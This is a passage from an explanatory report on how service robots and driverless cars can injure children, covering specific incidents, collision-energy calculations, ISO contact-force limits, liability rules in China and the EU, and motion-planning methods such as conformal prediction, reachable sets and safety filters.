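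The company used the missing alerts as evidence that the robot had not run over anyone. But by the company's own account the boy ran into the robot, and that didn't trigger an alert either. This isn't surprising, because a toddler of about 10 kilograms running into a robot of about 136 kilograms at one metre a second would change its speed by at most about 7 centimetres a second. A wheel climbing over a foot should produce a bigger jolt, so the missing alerts count somewhat against the mother's version, but they don't disprove it.

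Knightscope also changed its account of when the robot stopped, which affects how hard the blow was. In its written report, the company said the robot stopped when the boy hit it. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company said the robot had already stopped when he ran into it. Knightscope said the robot's camera had recorded the incident, but the mother thought the camera angles might have missed part of it. She also said a guard had told her that the robot had hurt another child that week, but Knightscope knew of no earlier incident in 25,000 miles of driving.

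### What makes a blow severe

The harm a moving robot can do depends on its speed and mass, how much the colliding surfaces give, and the area of contact. *派送机器人*, a specification sheet on a Hong Kong government website, describes a typical delivery robot. It weighs 50 kilograms, carries up to 20 kilograms per tray and travels at up to 4 kilometres an hour (1.11 metres a second).

The robot's energy of motion at top speed is ½ × 50 × 1.11², or about 31 joules. If a child is free to move, the blow doesn't have to absorb all of this, because the robot pushes the child along and both keep moving. Assuming that they don't bounce apart, the energy absorbed is:

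E = ½ × mM/(m + M) × v²

Here m is the child's mass, M is the robot's, and v is the speed at which they approach each other. For a 16-kilogram child, about the weight of a four-year-old, mM/(m + M) is 800/66 = 12.1 kilograms. If the child is standing still, E is ½ × 12.1 × 1.11², or about 7.5 joules.

| Situation | Energy absorbed |
|---|---|
| Robot at 2 km/h, child standing | 1.9 J |
| Robot at 4 km/h, child standing | 7.5 J |
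| The same, with a 20 kg load | 8.0 J |
| Robot stopped, child runs into it at 2 m/s | 24 J |
| Robot at 4 km/h, child against a wall | 31 J |
| The same, with a 20 kg load | 43 J |
| Robot at 4 km/h, child runs into it at 2 m/s | 59 J |

Halving the robot's speed cuts the energy to a quarter. Extra mass hardly matters as long as the child can move. A two-tonne car, like the driverless one that hit a child in Santa Monica, would raise the energy only to 9.8 joules at this speed. But a child trapped against a wall has to absorb nearly all the energy, and the load then adds 40%. A robot should therefore be slowest in narrow aisles and near walls, even if these areas are empty enough for it to go faster.

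A running child also adds energy to the collision. For a child, running into a stopped robot at two metres a second is about three times as bad as standing still and being hit by the robot at full speed. The robot should still stop, because the energy would be 59 joules if it kept going. But stopping isn't enough to protect a running child, so a robot needs soft surfaces and rounded edges as well as good brakes.

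Padding reduces the force of a blow by spreading it over a longer distance. The average force equals the energy divided by the distance over which the surfaces give. If 7.5 joules go into one centimetre of flesh, the force averages 750 newtons, roughly the weight of a 75-kilogram adult. Adding four centimetres of foam that compresses fully lowers the average to 150 newtons. Shape matters too, because 150 newtons from a flat panel the size of a hand is a shove, but from the corner of a tray it may break the skin.

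A child hit by a robot can be hurt more by the fall than by the collision. In this example, the robot would push the child away at about 0.84 metres a second, easily enough to knock a small child over. A head that falls 90 centimetres with nothing to slow it hits the floor at about 4.2 metres a second, nearly four times the robot's top speed. The Chaozhou child's brow may have split on the robot or on the floor, and padding the robot would soften only an impact with the robot.

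Total weight is a poor guide to how dangerous the other robots are. At its typical speed of about one mile an hour, the K5 has under 14 joules of kinetic energy, less than half as much as the much lighter delivery robot at top speed. The K5's weight becomes dangerous when a wheel rolls onto a foot. If one wheel carries a third of the load, it presses down with over 400 newtons, however slowly the robot moves. The Urumqi robot, which Prada identifies as a Unitree G1, weighs only about 32 kilograms, but the energy of its kick depends on how fast its foot moves. If three kilograms of its leg swing at five metres a second, they have 37.5 joules of kinetic energy, more than the whole delivery robot has at top speed.

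None of these calculations covers burns from hot soup that a robot is carrying. Half a litre cooling from 80 to 40 degrees gives off about 84,000 joules, some 2,700 times the energy of the moving robot. Even the small part of that heat that would enter a child's skin is enough to cause a serious burn. Carrying soup also makes it harder for the robot to stop safely. If it brakes at three metres per second squared, the liquid in a bowl 20 centimetres wide rises about three centimetres at the front edge, before any sloshing. An emergency stop that prevents a collision with a child could therefore spill hot soup on them, unless the bowl has a lid.

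### Contact limits measured on adults

The best-known limits on how hard a robot may press or hit a person come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, draws on experiments at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers there pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adult volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. In 2025 ISO moved this material into ISO 10218-2, its main safety standard for industrial robot systems.

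In the 2016 version, a robot may press steadily on an adult's hip with up to 180 newtons, on the lower leg with 130, on the belly with 110 and on the face with 65. For a brief blow, the limits for the body below the head are twice as high. The standard also limits pressure separately, so a robot cannot comply by keeping the total force low while concentrating it on a sharp edge.

These limits are cautious for the people they cover, because pain usually begins well before injury. But they include no values for children. The specification is for workplaces, where the people near a robot are employees, and it would be unethical for researchers to press a probe into young children until it hurt.

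A child's height changes which part of the body a robot hits, so reducing the adult limits in proportion to body weight would not solve the problem. A tray edge 90 centimetres above the floor hits an adult at the hip, where the limit is 180 newtons, but hits a four-year-old in the face, where even an adult's limit is 65 newtons. Designers who expect their robot to be used around children should therefore assume that any part of it at that height may hit a face. The delivery robot in the example is 115 centimetres tall, so this applies to most of its upper half.

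The limit for a brief blow to an adult's belly is 220 newtons. At top speed, the example robot would hit the child with an average force of 750 newtons if the child's flesh gave way by only one centimetre. At half speed, the average would be just under 190 newtons. Peak forces are higher than averages, so the robot would need padding even at half speed.

ISO 13482 is more relevant to children because it covers robots that assist people outside factories. Its 2014 edition requires manufacturers to consider people with different levels of knowledge and physical ability, and people who move unexpectedly. These groups include children, but the edition sets no force limits for them. According to its introduction, a future edition might add figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. ISO has since been revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly.

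### Product rules in Europe and China

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a robot, a manufacturer will have to assess the risks of its intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that goes against the instructions but results from readily predictable human behaviour. It is easy to predict that a child might climb on a restaurant robot or stick a hand between its trays, so a manufacturer can't deal with the risk just by forbidding such behaviour in the manual. The regulation sets no numerical force limits for anyone, so the manufacturer would still have to justify a safe figure for children.

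It also requires an outside body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour wholly or partly evolves by itself. This could apply to software that detects people and stops the robot, if the software keeps learning. The test methods, which are mostly left to technical standards, will determine whether the assessor checks how well the software detects a three-year-old.

Walking robots pose a problem that standards for wheeled machines don't address. A wheeled robot usually becomes safe when it loses power, but a humanoid may fall over, so pressing the emergency stop could drop a 32-kilogram robot onto a child standing next to it. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance. The standard is for industrial robots, so even after publication it wouldn't cover a robot performing at an amusement park.

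China has national standards in force on general robot safety and on household and similar service robots, the People's Daily reports. In August 2026 its industry ministry published a draft guide to standards for humanoid robots and asked for comments. Such a guide sets out which standards the country should write, and doesn't itself require safety measures such as a fence around a robot in a science museum. Zhang Li, a law professor, has proposed requiring approval and a safety assessment before humanoids enter shopping centres, schools and similar places, and requiring operators to report accidents.

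The city of Shenzhen has a scheme that recognises products that exceed ordinary standards. Its rules for restaurant robots, *深圳标准先进性评价细则 商用室内送餐机器人* (2023), start from four national standards, all voluntary, as the "T" in their "GB/T" numbers indicates. One covers meal-delivery robots in general. The other three, two on electromagnetic interference and one on electrical safety, don't address what happens when a child runs into a robot.

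### Who pays, and who has the evidence

When a robot injures someone, some combination of its manufacturer, seller, operator and the people involved is liable, because the robot itself can't be. Under China's civil code, the injured person can claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the harm. The business that runs a restaurant or mall is liable if it failed in its duty to keep visitors safe. If a third person caused the injury, that person is liable first, and a business that failed in its duty pays a supplementary share.

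The last rule could matter in the Wuhan incident. If the boy started the robot dog, the main claim might be against him, which in practice means his parents. That would be strange if the shop had handed him the remote control, and the girl's family would probably argue that the shop's carelessness was the main cause.

Responsibility in Xiangyang is harder to divide because three organisations were involved. A lawyer interviewed by Ziniu News said that the contractor should in principle be responsible for its operator's mistake, but that the museum still had its own safety duty even though it had outsourced the work. The kindergarten's share would depend on how well it had organised and supervised the visit. The family wanted 150,000 yuan, including the cost of future treatment for scars and teeth. The contractor offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs, as humanitarian aid rather than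 compensation, and the family refused.

Families usually lack evidence of why the robot moved as it did. A parent may have a video of the collision, but the company has the logs that could show whether the robot detected the child, ignored the child or followed a command. China's Supreme People's Court addressed part of this problem in a September 2026 opinion on AI disputes. Article 9 confirms that producers and sellers are liable for harm from defective AI products. Article 17 lets people ask a court to collect evidence they cannot obtain themselves, and lets the court do so on its own initiative where necessary. The Chaozhou case suggests why this matters for safety as well as compensation. If a court divides the loss without examining the logs, the manufacturer has little idea what to fix.

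The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one was likely.

Both approaches work best if the robot recorded the relevant data. Since May 2026, the city of Hangzhou has encouraged companies to give each robot a code that traces its production, sale, maintenance and disposal. Those records could reveal a missed repair, but a family would also need to know what the sensors detected, what command the robot received and when it began to brake.

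## How should a robot plan around a person whose next move it cannot predict?

A log of when a robot began to brake is useful only if someone can say when it should have begun, which depends on where the child might have gone next. A robot cannot predict exactly what a person will do, but it can still plan safely if it allows for enough of the things they might do. Engineers represent these possibilities in four main ways, and each has a weakness that shows up around children.

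### How much room a robot needs to stop

A hypothetical delivery robot is travelling at 1.2 metres a second. Its sensors and software take 0.3 seconds to react, during which it covers 0.36 metres. It then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, which takes 0.8 seconds and another 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.48 metres. In total it needs 0.84 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop.

A child running straight at the robot at 3 metres a second covers 3.3 metres in 1.1 seconds. The robot must begin stopping when the child is about 4.1 metres away if it is to be still when they meet. For an adult walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second, the distance is 2.4 metres.

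| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Distance needed, running child | Distance needed, walking adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 1.1 s | 4.1 m | 2.4 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.7 s | 2.4 m | 1.3 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.6 m | 0.8 m |

At half speed, the robot needs no more room to stop for a running child than it needs at full speed for a walking adult. Slowing down therefore makes up for a good deal of bad prediction. But these distances ensure only that the robot has stopped by the time of any contact, and the child may still run into it. They also assume that the robot can see the child from 4 metres away, and a parked car may block its view.

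### People as bodies pushed by forces

The oldest of the four methods, the social-force model, treats each person as if forces were acting on them. One force pulls the person towards their goal, while others push them away from walls and other people. The sum of these forces gives the direction and acceleration of the person's next step. Engineers use the model both to predict how pedestrians will move and to steer robots, hoping that a robot that moves like a pedestrian will be easier to walk near.

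*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) treats each person as pushing the robot with a force of 183.5 × exp(−d/1.9) newtons, where d is the person's distance in metres. The robot aims for a speed of 2.0 × exp(−S/140) metres a second, where S is the sum of all the pushes. Ignoring any push from walls, one person 3 metres away lowers the target speed from 2.0 to 1.5 metres a second, and one person a metre away lowers it to 0.9. Four people a metre away lower it to below 0.1, so a small group of curious children that close would almost stop the robot.

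The formula depends only on distance, so a child standing 3 metres away repels the robot as strongly as one sprinting from the same spot. The team therefore tested a version based on projected time to collision, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the robot and the person are approaching each other. They ran 200 trials in a corridor with ten men, average age 22.9. With the time-based version, the robot slowed earlier and kept a larger margin, though some of the men interpreted its near-stops as hesitation. Adding a two-second forecast of everyone's movement made little difference.

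The larger problem with using the model to predict children's movements is that it assumes obstacles repel people, but a robot often attracts children. The model would predict that a curious child will veer away when the child is coming closer. It also assumes that people are pulled towards a fixed goal, which a child playing tag doesn't have.

A robot can be mathematically proven stable around pedestrians and still hit one. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) proves that a force-steered robot is stable in the sense that quantities such as its speed stay within limits, provided that pedestrians' own behaviour does too.

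### Predictors that learn from recorded paths

A learned trajectory predictor is trained on recordings of real people. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) uses the usual set-up, in which a neural network takes eight of a person's positions, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Training adjusts the network until its predictions resemble what the recorded people did next.

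If half the recorded people went left around an obstacle and half went right, a network that gives only one answer may predict the average, a path straight into the obstacle. Many predictors therefore produce several possible paths. They combine the person's past movement with a random number to generate one path, then repeat this with other random numbers. The resulting set can still miss rare moves. If a predictor correctly assigns a 5% chance to a child turning back, a set of 20 paths will include no such move 36% of the time.

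Predictions also reflect how the people in the recordings moved. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* uses data that a robot collected on a university campus in Linz, Austria. *GDPR-Aware Trajectory Sharing for ISAC-Assisted Robot Navigation* (2026) uses pedestrian data from a widely used collection called "Students". Few children are likely to appear in either. The network also has much less than 3.2 seconds of movement to work with when a child has just come into view.

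### Error bounds, and why adult data cannot cover children

A robot can use a predictor more safely if it has an estimate of how wrong the predictor tends to be. Conformal prediction uses past errors to compute a bound on the next one. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner based on this method.

The method needs recordings that the predictor did not train on. For each recording, the engineers measure the distance between the predicted position, say one second ahead, and the true position. They then sort these errors from smallest to largest. With k recordings and an acceptable failure rate δ, the bound is the error at place (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 recordings and a failure rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest error. If that error is half a metre, the planner keeps the robot at least half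 a metre from the predicted position, plus an allowance for the widths of the robot and the person. To keep the combined failure rate for five future moments within 10%, the engineers can allow each moment 2%, which means using the 98th smallest error for each.

This works with any predictor, because a bad one gets bigger circles. But the 90% guarantee holds only if the new person comes from the same population as the recorded ones. The proof assumes that the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, and there is no reason to expect that of a child's error if the list contains only adults' errors. The circles might then contain 85% of children or 10%, and the theorem can't be used to work out which.

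Adding some children to the recordings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 5% of the people in the data are children. If the circles contain 94.7% of the adults and none of the children, they still contain 90% of everyone, so the guarantee holds even though the method fails for every child.

A separate bound for children would fix this, and the formula needs only nine recordings of children for a 90% bound, or 99 for a 99% bound. However, the recorded children would have to resemble the ones the robot meets. Recordings of toddlers at a museum are poor evidence of how ten-year-olds move when playing football. The robot would also have to identify which people are children before applying the bound.

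Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot's movements don't change what people do, which is likely to be wrong for children. They consider it roughly true of a cautious car among pedestrians, but it is plainly false for a child who is blocking a robot to see how it reacts. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) partly addresses this problem by recalculating the bounds for each plan the robot considers, but its tests were all in simulation.

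### What adaptive calibration restores

Adaptive methods correct the bound while the robot is working. In Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the correction takes one line:

a(new) = a(old) + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the failure rate the operator wants, *a* is the rate the method currently uses to choose the bound, γ sets the size of each correction, and "miss" is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers *a* by 0.0045, which widens the next bound. Each success raises *a* by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

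This restores the 90% rate as a long-run average, even if people's behaviour changes unexpectedly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the original because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions, the actual failure rate is within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of the target, or 181/T with these settings. At ten predictions a second, the robot would need about six minutes to guarantee a rate within five percentage points of the target. After ten seconds the formula guarantees nothing, and a running child can reach the robot well before then. A larger γ shortens the wait but makes the bounds swing more widely. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) reduces this problem by running several values of γ at once and favouring whichever has worked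 best recently.

The robot can check a one-second forecast only after that second has passed, so correcting its forecasts faster does not remove the delay. A long-run average can also hide failures with children, as a mixed dataset can. A robot that meets mostly adults could reach its 90% target even if its forecasts were wrong for nearly every child.

### Every place the person could reach

The reachable set contains every place a person could get to within a given time, whatever they decide to do, so a robot can calculate it without any record of their past behaviour. If someone can move in any direction at up to v metres a second, the set after t seconds is a circle of radius v × t. For a child who can run at up to 3 metres a second, the radius after 1.1 seconds is 3.3 metres, and the child will still be inside the circle if they stop, swerve or turn round.

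The guarantee fails if a person moves faster than the assumed top speed, and older children can run faster than 3 metres a second. Adults can too, so the 2.4 metres in the stopping example do not come from a true reachable set. A circle based on 1.4 metres a second assumes that the adult will keep walking. Adults and children differ less in what they can do than in how likely they are to do it suddenly, so a robot that gives adults less room is still predicting their behaviour.

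Reachable sets also become hard to calculate for machines with complicated movements. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, save time by calculating only how far something can move in one direction, such as towards the robot. This was about three times as fast as calculating the full set and accurate to within 5% in the directions they report. They tested it on simulated vehicles, which, unlike children, can't step sideways.

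### Filters that override the planner

A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors. It lets through commands that meet a safety rule and changes others as little as possible to make them comply. One common rule is a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach a person and tightens the limit as the robot gets closer.

*BIG-CBF* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the function as h = d² − D², where d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the person, and D is the smallest distance allowed, including a margin for errors. The filter limits how fast h can shrink to a fixed multiple of its current value. When d is close to D, h is almost zero, so the robot can hardly move any closer.

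Suppose D is 1 metre and the multiple is 2 per second. The robot and the person may then approach each other at no more than d − 1/d metres a second. That limit is 2.7 metres a second when they are 3 metres apart, 1.5 at 2 metres and zero at 1 metre. If the robot from the stopping example drives towards a child who is standing still, the filter starts to slow it only when they are 1.8 metres apart.

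If the child runs towards the robot at 3 metres a second, the filter intervenes at 4.4 metres. By 3.3 metres it commands a complete stop, and closer than that it commands the robot to reverse. The gap shrinks from 4.4 to 3.3 metres in about a third of a second, but the robot needs 1.1 seconds to stop. A filter that ignores braking time therefore gives commands that the robot can't carry out. Li, Wang and colleagues widen D to allow for delays and errors in movement, but their guarantee depends on the true error staying within that allowance.

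A safety rule based on reachability can account for the robot's braking. Derajić (2026) explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot may still be some distance from an obstacle and already be unable to avoid it. His method calculates in advance which combinations of position and speed still allow the robot to avoid a collision. This calculation is too slow to repeat for each new scene, so he trains neural networks to approximate the result. The networks can only subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle, so an error can't make occupied space look free, but it can still make the robot underestimate how much room it needs to brake.

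### When caution stops the robot for good

A robot that never enters any place where someone might be can be unable to move at all. Lindemann and colleagues call this the robot freezing problem. One common simulation puts 20 people in an area of 12 by 12 metres. If each can walk at 1.4 metres a second, each can reach a circle of 7.45 square metres within 1.1 seconds. The 20 circles total 149 square metres, more than the 144 square metres of floor, although some of them overlap. For 20 children running at 3 metres a second, the total is 684 square metres.

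Adaptive error bounds can have the same effect. With the settings above, 23 misses in a row push a below zero, and the method then sets the bound to infinity, so the planner has to treat the person as if they could be anywhere.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, show the effect of this in simulation. Their robot had to cross a 10-by-10-metre area against a stream of eight people. A planner that treated adaptive bounds as strict limits took over 100 seconds on average and never reached its goal in time. CoCoNav reached the goal in nine runs out of ten, taking about 39 seconds.

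CoCoNav first plans a path that can cross the bounds but is penalised for doing so. It then checks the path against the full bounds. If the path fails, it checks a short list of alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or braking while turning. If these all fail, it brakes anyway and records that it found no action it could certify as safe. In a separate comparison, the final check increased the average closest distance to a person from 52 to 56 centimetres and added two seconds to the journey.

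The success rates measure only whether the robot arrived in time. In one test, CoCoNav's planner succeeded in every run but came close enough to someone to count as a collision in 20% of them. The planner's mathematical guarantee does not cover people the sensors miss or moments when the planner finds no action it can certify. Both are likely when several children crowd around a low robot.

Instead of freezing, the robot can also move slowly through places that people could reach, as long as it can stop before contact. The robot in the stopping example could travel at 0.42 metres a second with a walking adult one metre away, but at only 0.04 metres a second with a child at that distance who might run at it. Relaxing this rule further is reasonable among commuters, who usually make way. Among children at arm's length, a robot that stays put is probably behaving correctly, and a member of staff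 can step in to help it.

Filters can also leave a robot stuck when there is plenty of space. Li, Wang and colleagues ran 3,600 simulated journeys with eight navigation methods, all using the same final filter, and recorded no collisions. But a robot that headed straight for its goal and relied on the filter reached it only 68.67% of the time. When an obstacle was straight ahead, the filter cancelled the forward movement without choosing a side to pass on. Adding software that compared six manoeuvres, including passing on either side and giving way, raised the success rate to 99.78%. A real robot completed 7 of 15 journeys with the filter alone and all 15 with the added software.

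### What happened when simulated people sped up

Two recent experiments tested what happens when people stop behaving as they did in training, which is the closest available substitute for a test with children. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot by trial and error in a simulated crowd, rewarding it for reaching its goal and penalizing it for entering the adaptive error circles around people. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaced the circles with ellipses, because prediction errors are often larger in one direction than in others.

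| Robot | Change in the simulated crowd | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | A fifth of people can move at up to 2 m/s | 2.9% | 12.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | People walk in tight groups | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Li, Guo and Li | A stream crosses the robot's path at about 1.8 m/s | 2.2% | 21.4% |
| Li, Guo and Li | Three-quarters of people speed up during the run | 2.2% | 24.3% |

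Both robots did better than the older methods they were compared with. When some people rushed, the best earlier method that Yao and colleagues tested collided in 27% of runs. Li, Guo and Li compared their robot with Yao and colleagues' robot, which collided in 27% of runs in the crossing stream. Still, a collision in every fourth or fifth run would be unacceptable in a shopping mall, and the fastest simulated people were slower than the running child in the stopping example.

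The robot seems to have gained more from learning to account for its own uncertainty than from better prediction. When Yao and colleagues replaced their learned predictor with the assumption that everyone keeps a constant speed and direction, the collision rate with rushing people stayed at 12.75%. A forecast also added little in the corridor trials.

Li, Guo and Li also measured how often the bounds contained the person's next position, against a target of 90%. In the crossing stream, ten seconds into the run, the circles did so only 52% of the time and the ellipses 74%. By 20 seconds both were back to about 90%, but many runs had ended by then, so the recovery may partly reflect which runs were left. The software also capped the circles at a radius of one metre so that the robot could keep moving, which means the guarantee is lost when errors are large. The safety cost covered only the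 next half second, less than half the time the robot in the stopping example needs to stop.

None of these teams reports including a child, even in the demonstrations on real robots. The people in the corridor trials were young men, and most of the others were simulated. No simulated person walked up to the robot out of curiosity. The results show that these methods work less well when people move faster than expected, but not how often such a robot would hit a child.

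### When the robot cannot tell whether someone is a child

All of this is easier if the robot can identify children, but often it will have only a probability. A small figure 4 metres away might be a seven-year-old, a short adult or someone bending down. Many classifiers output only the most likely category. If the figure has a 20% chance of being a child, a robot using such a classifier will treat them as an adult, and it will be wrong in one in five such cases.

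It makes more sense to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the person is a child, c the cost of slowing down needlessly for an adult, and L the average cost of treating a child as an adult. The robot should slow down if pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which is the same as:

p > c / (c + L)

If treating a child as an adult is 50 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the probability that the person is a child is 20%, the robot should clearly slow down, even though the person is four times as likely to be an adult. Nobody can measure L precisely, because it combines the chance of a collision with the value of avoiding an injury, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The threshold is about 5% with a ratio of 20 and about 0.5% with a ratio of 200, both far below the 50% at which "child" becomes the more likely label.

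The needless delay can also be very short. If the robot starts to brake at 4.1 metres because it is unsure, slows for 0.4 seconds, recognises an adult and speeds up again at the same rate, it loses about a fifth of a second. Waiting for certainty is far worse if the person turns out to be a child, because by 2.4 metres the robot can no longer stop in time. The sensible default is therefore to treat an unidentified person as a child until the robot has good evidence otherwise.

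This can go wrong if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. If it gives a 1% chance when the true figure is 10%, the robot will keep going when it should slow down. If it can never give a figure below 2% for anyone, the robot will drive very slowly past everyone. Choosing among several speeds would help, since driving at 0.6 metres a second already gives a running child as much margin as a walking adult gets when the robot drives at full speed.

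Designers face a similar choice when they train a robot. If children are 2% of the people it meets, bad results with them barely affect its average score. Li, Guo and Li adjust the safety penalty according to the average result in the worst 5% of runs, a measure called conditional value at risk. In their test with people who sped up, a robot trained this way collided in 25% of runs, compared with 30% for Yao and colleagues' robot, when both used ordinary circles. This kind of measure would give more weight to accidents with children even if the robot couldn't recognise a child, but only if the training included people who behave like children.

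## How should a driverless car behave where a child may run out?

A car's sensors cannot identify a child who is still behind another vehicle, so the car has to be at a suitable speed before the child comes into view. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, let out a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car turned left into 24th Street and was travelling at 17 miles an hour when a nine-year-old girl crossed in front of it from between two stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Her injuries were minor and she didn't need an ambulance.

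The fullest public account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on its kerb side, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. She was coming from the Waymo car's left, and it hit her near its right headlight, when she had almost cleared its path.

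The only figure for the car's speed at impact comes from Waymo. The company says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 miles an hour when it touched her. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*). That may affect legal blame, but a car near a school has to allow for children who do this.

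Neither federal agency has published a finding from its investigation. The NTSB's account of 3 March 2026 is preliminary, and the agency still listed the case as open in September. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, opened its investigation on 28 January. Reuters mentioned that investigation in November but reported no outcome.

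### One mile an hour slower

Braking at a steady rate over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed:

impact speed² = approach speed² − constant

For this collision, the constant is 17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253. A car braking over the same distance would have stopped just in time from √253 ≈ 15.9 miles an hour.

| Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | The car stops in time |
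| 16 mph | 2 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph |

This calculation assumes that the car starts braking at the same distance from the girl, brakes equally hard, and reaches her while she is in the same place. The first and last assumptions slightly understate how well a slower car would do, because it would travel less far before its brakes took effect, and she might have been out of its way by the time it arrived. The calculation also takes Waymo's figure as exactly 6 mph. If the true figure was 5 mph, the car could have stopped in time from 16.2 mph.

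The speed limit on that stretch was 25 miles an hour. A car driving at the limit would have hit the girl at 19, with about ten times the energy of the actual collision. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor, said in Waymo's favour that its cars keep to the limit near schools, while many human drivers don't.

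But the collision happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. If the car had kept to 15 mph for another couple of seconds, it would probably not have hit her.

The car may have obeyed both speed limits. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and its software and brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, it would have detected the girl about 5 metres before hitting her. That would be 7 metres past the end of the slower zone, far enough to speed up from 15 to 17 mph with fairly gentle acceleration. NHTSA is looking at whether the car obeyed the posted limits, but even if it did, there were as many children just beyond the slower zone as inside it.

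Even 15 miles an hour isn't always safe. If the car had been one metre closer when the girl came out, it would have hit her at about 5 miles an hour if it was doing 15, and at about 10 if it was doing 17. Nobody knows beforehand where a child will appear, so a car needs a way to choose its speed that doesn't rely on the child appearing far enough away.

### Planning for a child the sensors cannot see

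To plan for occlusion, the software first maps the areas next to the road that the sensors can't see, such as the gap in front of a parked van. It treats each one as if a pedestrian were standing at its edge, about to step out. It then calculates this imaginary pedestrian's reachable set to find how soon they could be in front of the car, and picks a speed low enough for the car to stop within that time.

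Let g be the sideways gap between the parked vehicles and the car's path, and w the speed of the child. The child needs g/w seconds to get in front of the car. If the car takes r seconds to react and brakes at a metres per second squared, it needs r + v/a seconds to stop from speed v. It will have stopped before the child arrives as long as:

v ≤ a × (g/w − r)

A child running at 3 metres a second covers a 2-metre gap in 0.67 seconds. With the same braking and reaction time as before, the highest safe speed is 7 × (0.67 − 0.2) = 3.3 metres a second, or about 7 miles an hour.

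| Gap to the parked vehicles | Child running at 3 m/s | Child walking at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 mph | 8 mph |
| 2 m | 7 mph | 19 mph |
| 3 m | 13 mph | 30 mph |

If the child is running, each extra metre of room lets the car go about 5 miles an hour faster. A car on a wide, empty road can gain a lot by moving away from the parked vehicles, but on a narrow street with oncoming traffic it can only slow down. The table also assumes that the sensors detect the child just as she steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Roof sensors may detect her earlier over the bonnet of a low car, but a tall SUV can hide a nine-year-old completely.

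The rule would have been very strict in Santa Monica. On the same assumptions, about 0.9 seconds passed between the car detecting the girl and hitting her. At 3 metres a second, she would have covered 2.7 metres in that time, most of it across the front of the car, which suggests a gap of roughly a metre. With that gap, the rule would have limited the car to 2 miles an hour.

If cars drove past every row of parked vehicles at that speed, traffic would come to a halt. Robots have the same freezing problem in crowds. Designers therefore have to relax the rule according to how likely it is that someone is hidden there, which depends partly on whether a school is nearby and on the time of day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the agency's investigation, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.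 A car's sensors can detect all of these well before any child runs out, and their presence makes a hidden child far more likely than on the same street at noon.

The two agencies differ on a detail that affects this estimate. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB, working from video, describes it as part of a queue at a stop sign. Drivers in a queue may only be waiting to move off, but a driver who double-parks outside a school at drop-off time is quite likely letting a child out. Still, the girl got out of a queuing car, so software that checked only for double-parked cars would have missed her. An opening door would be better evidence that a child is getting out, though hers was on the far side of the SUV.

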